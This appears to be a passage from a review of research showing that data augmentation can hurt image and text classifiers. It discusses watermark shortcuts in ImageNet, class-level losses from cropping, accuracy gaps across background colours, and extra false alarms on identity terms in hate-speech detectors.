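Swapping backgrounds made the network less sensitive to backgrounds but apparently more reliant on the watermark as a sign of a carton. A plausible reason is that the watermark lies over the carton, so cutting out the carton and pasting it elsewhere takes the watermark along. But *SwordBench* (2026) notes that ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point increase is three pictures. Across all 1,000 classes, the loss from the watermark shrank slightly.

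The results for MixUp also depend on how much of the network is trained. When Li and colleagues trained all of it, MixUp slightly reduced the carton gain and the loss from mismatched backgrounds. It reduced the overall loss from the watermark more, from about 27 points to 12.3 in one of their tables and to 18.6 in another. CutMix reduced the carton gain from 40 to 22 points but again increased the loss from mismatched backgrounds, from 5.5 to 6.3. This increase is the best-supported harm in the study because CutMix's effect on backgrounds was in the same direction on UrbanCars, Waterbirds and ImageNet.

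### Uneven accuracy across background colours

A high average can also hide differences within a class. In *Better May Not Be Fairer*, Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022) labelled the 20,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by main background colour and measured how much a ResNet-18's accuracy varied between colours within each class. The spread below is a standard deviation in percentage points, combined over the classes. AutoAugment searches for a good combination of simple image changes.

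| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 spread | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 95.2% | 2.24 | 78.5% | 12.24 |
| MixUp | 96.0% | 2.17 | 77.9% | 11.94 |
| Cutout | 95.9% | 1.91 | 78.2% | 12.45 |
| CutMix | 96.2% | 1.91 | 78.9% | 12.62 |
| AutoAugment | 95.8% | 2.11 | 78.6% | 11.74 |

Chiu and colleagues found that every augmentation they tested on CIFAR-10 raised average accuracy but left most of the variation in accuracy across background colours. On CIFAR-100, MixUp and Cutout did not raise average accuracy. Chiu and colleagues conclude that common augmentations do not stop networks from relying on background colour.

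Much of this spread is due to chance, because many of the groups are tiny. Only eight of the 1,000 deer in CIFAR-10 have a white background, so a single mistake there lowers the group's accuracy by 12.5 points. If background colour had no effect, the paper's formula would still give a spread of about 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 10 or 11 on CIFAR-100. Part of the reduction with CutMix also comes simply from its making fewer mistakes, since chance differences shrink as mistakes become rarer. A real effect of background colour probably remains on CIFAR-10, but it is much smaller than the raw spread.

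### Classes that lose accuracy

Another audit examined random cropping, one of the most widely used image augmentations. Each crop usually keeps between 8% and 100% of the picture and is enlarged to full size. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun found in 2022 that strong random cropping raises average accuracy on ImageNet but lowers accuracy on some classes by as much as 20 points.

According to *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024), augmentation can hurt accuracy on some classes because classes overlap. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network tends to call pictures of wheels cars. Cropping can strengthen a spurious correlation in the same way. If the crop of a graduate in an academic gown contains only the mortarboard, the network learns to predict "academic gown" from the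 hat.

Many of the losses are not real mistakes. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and stronger cropping merely shifts the network's predictions between them. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored the predictions with newer labels that accept every plausible answer. For the 50 classes with the largest losses, the average drop shrank from about 5 points to 1, and no class lost more than 11. Selecting the largest of 1,000 losses also exaggerates them somewhat, because each class has only 50 test pictures. Some confusions remained after rescoring, including frying pans with woks and, more worryingly, bath towels with pillows.

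Turning off augmentation for the classes it harmed made matters worse and left crops of wheels labelled "car" in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues instead weakened the cropping for the 50 classes, including "car", that gained the most false predictions.

| Cropping | All classes | 50 most affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
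| None for the affected classes | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Weaker for classes that attract mistakes | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Better targeting recovered just under half the difference between strong and mild cropping, but lowered scores by 0.1 points on average. These scores use ImageNet's original labels, so part of the recovery may again reflect only which synonym the network predicts.

MixUp can have similar effects. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it may increase confusion between related classes on CIFAR-100. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends this research to methods that blend images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that a redesigned scheme narrowed the differences between classes on five datasets.

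### False alarms on identity terms

Edits to text can do harm even when they change a relevant word. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers for sexism and hate speech in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* One edit turned "Females should not commentate on sport" into "AI should not commentate on sport", which is no longer sexist.

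They replaced part of the original training data with such edits, keeping its size the same. On posts from another source, BERT's macro F1 (which gives both classes equal weight and has a maximum of 1) rose from 0.56 to 0.66 for detecting sexism and from 0.63 to 0.66 for detecting hate speech. On data from the original source, it fell by 0.03 for sexism and 0.05 for hate speech.

The two sentences about sport differ only in the word "females", so a classifier can fit the pair by treating that word as a sign of sexism. It may then flag "Females have commentated on sport for decades". The word is necessary for the sexism in the original sentence but far from sufficient. The sexism data make the problem worse because they contain only edits from sexist to harmless. Of these edits, 79% change a gendered word, so gendered words are likely to become rarer among the harmless examples. In a simple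 word-counting classifier, gendered words and slurs moved up the list of the most influential features.

In a follow-up, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on posts that mention gender or identity and on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences designed to expose faults in hate-speech detectors. The first figure in each cell is for training on original data and the second is for training that includes edits.

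| Task | Test | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Posts | 16% → 37% | 64% → 33% |
| Hate speech | Posts | 36% → 43% | 44% → 24% |
| Sexism | HateCheck | 32% → 49% | 57% → 41% |
| Hate speech | HateCheck | 24% → 8% | 35% → 13% |

The edits reduced missed cases in every test but increased false alarms in three of the four. Whether the edits help overall depends on how common sexist posts are. About half of the posts in the first test are sexist. If only 2% of 10,000 posts were sexist, the classifier trained with edits would catch 62 more sexist posts and wrongly flag 2,058 more harmless ones, some of which could be from people reporting abuse.

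A classifier that flagged more posts of every kind would also miss fewer cases and raise more false alarms. Sen and colleagues did not compare the classifiers at an equal number of flags, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the increase in false alarms comes from identity terms.

But the exception in the last row supports their explanation. Only 23% of the hate-speech edits change an identity term, while 55% change a word that expresses feeling. BERT trained with these edits correctly accepted sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims", which the classifier trained on original data had flagged. Training only on edits to identity terms or gendered words gave the most false alarms on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing those edits equally with other kinds reduced false alarms without lowering the overall score. The ranking of the edit types was less clear on real posts.

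A more varied mixture of edits could include "Females should commentate on sport", which keeps the gendered word and removes the sexism. Edited natural language inference data also strengthened the link between negation and contradiction because the edits lacked variety.

### Removing several shortcuts together

One defense of augmentation is that these harms come from incomplete or badly chosen edits. Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, uses one augmentation for each known shortcut. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image and another on the originals. A classifier then predicts which kind of change a test image shows and weights the layers accordingly.

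On UrbanCars, the ensemble gave 94.6% accuracy with an unusual background, 94.0% with an unusual object and 90.8% with both. On ImageNet, it reduced the overall loss from the watermark to 6.2 points, the carton gain to 10 points and the loss from mismatched backgrounds to 3.8 points, while ordinary accuracy fell by 0.1 points. A single final layer trained with all the augmentations also avoided the trade-off, doing no worse than standard training on any of the shortcut measures, but it hardly improved the loss from backgrounds.

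Li and colleagues had favourable conditions on UrbanCars, because they used the true outlines of the cars and objects and swapped exactly the two cues that the test measures. In Alavi's results, exact edits of both cues raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 94.1%, but accuracy reached only 72.0% when a generative model made the edits. Many of the generated edits left the shortcut in place, and on the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true type of background.

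Mistakes in the edits can also undo the benefit. In Alavi's Waterbirds test with a watermark, training on swapped backgrounds gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.4%. When 5% of the edits also swapped in a bird of the other kind but kept the old label, that accuracy fell to 63.4%. Editing the watermark as well made the network less sensitive to such mistakes.

The evidence is sparser for language. Alavi trained a natural language inference model on twelve kinds of rewriting together, which raised its accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%. Using all twelve matched or beat every attempt to select the most useful kinds. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey on language models, leaves the interaction of several shortcuts to future research. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to reduce several shortcuts in transformers, also describes their interactions as unknown. The closest example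 from language-model training is probably Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty, which made answers shorter but overconfident.

Like augmentation, regularisation against shortcuts can have side effects. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that it can suppress core features too.

### Harms that nobody has labelled

An audit can find only the harms that its test data reveal. Chiu and colleagues had to label background colours to measure differences between them, and researchers had used ImageNet for more than a decade before Li and colleagues reported the watermark. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that the usual tests confirm that a model avoids certain known shortcuts, but not that it uses meaningful features instead.

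Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs and removed only four of them in training. On test pictures where only the other four were misleading, accuracy fell by 42.4 points. An auditor who knew about only the first four would have missed this drop. Alavi also derived an upper limit on a model's error after edits, but it covers only the kinds of edit that someone has thought to make.

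Class labels allow a partial check without a list of shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second model with milder augmentation and comparing the two models' false positives and false negatives for each class. This would reveal that a model has started to label wheels as cars, but not that it recognises cartons by their watermarks, unless some test pictures show one without the other.
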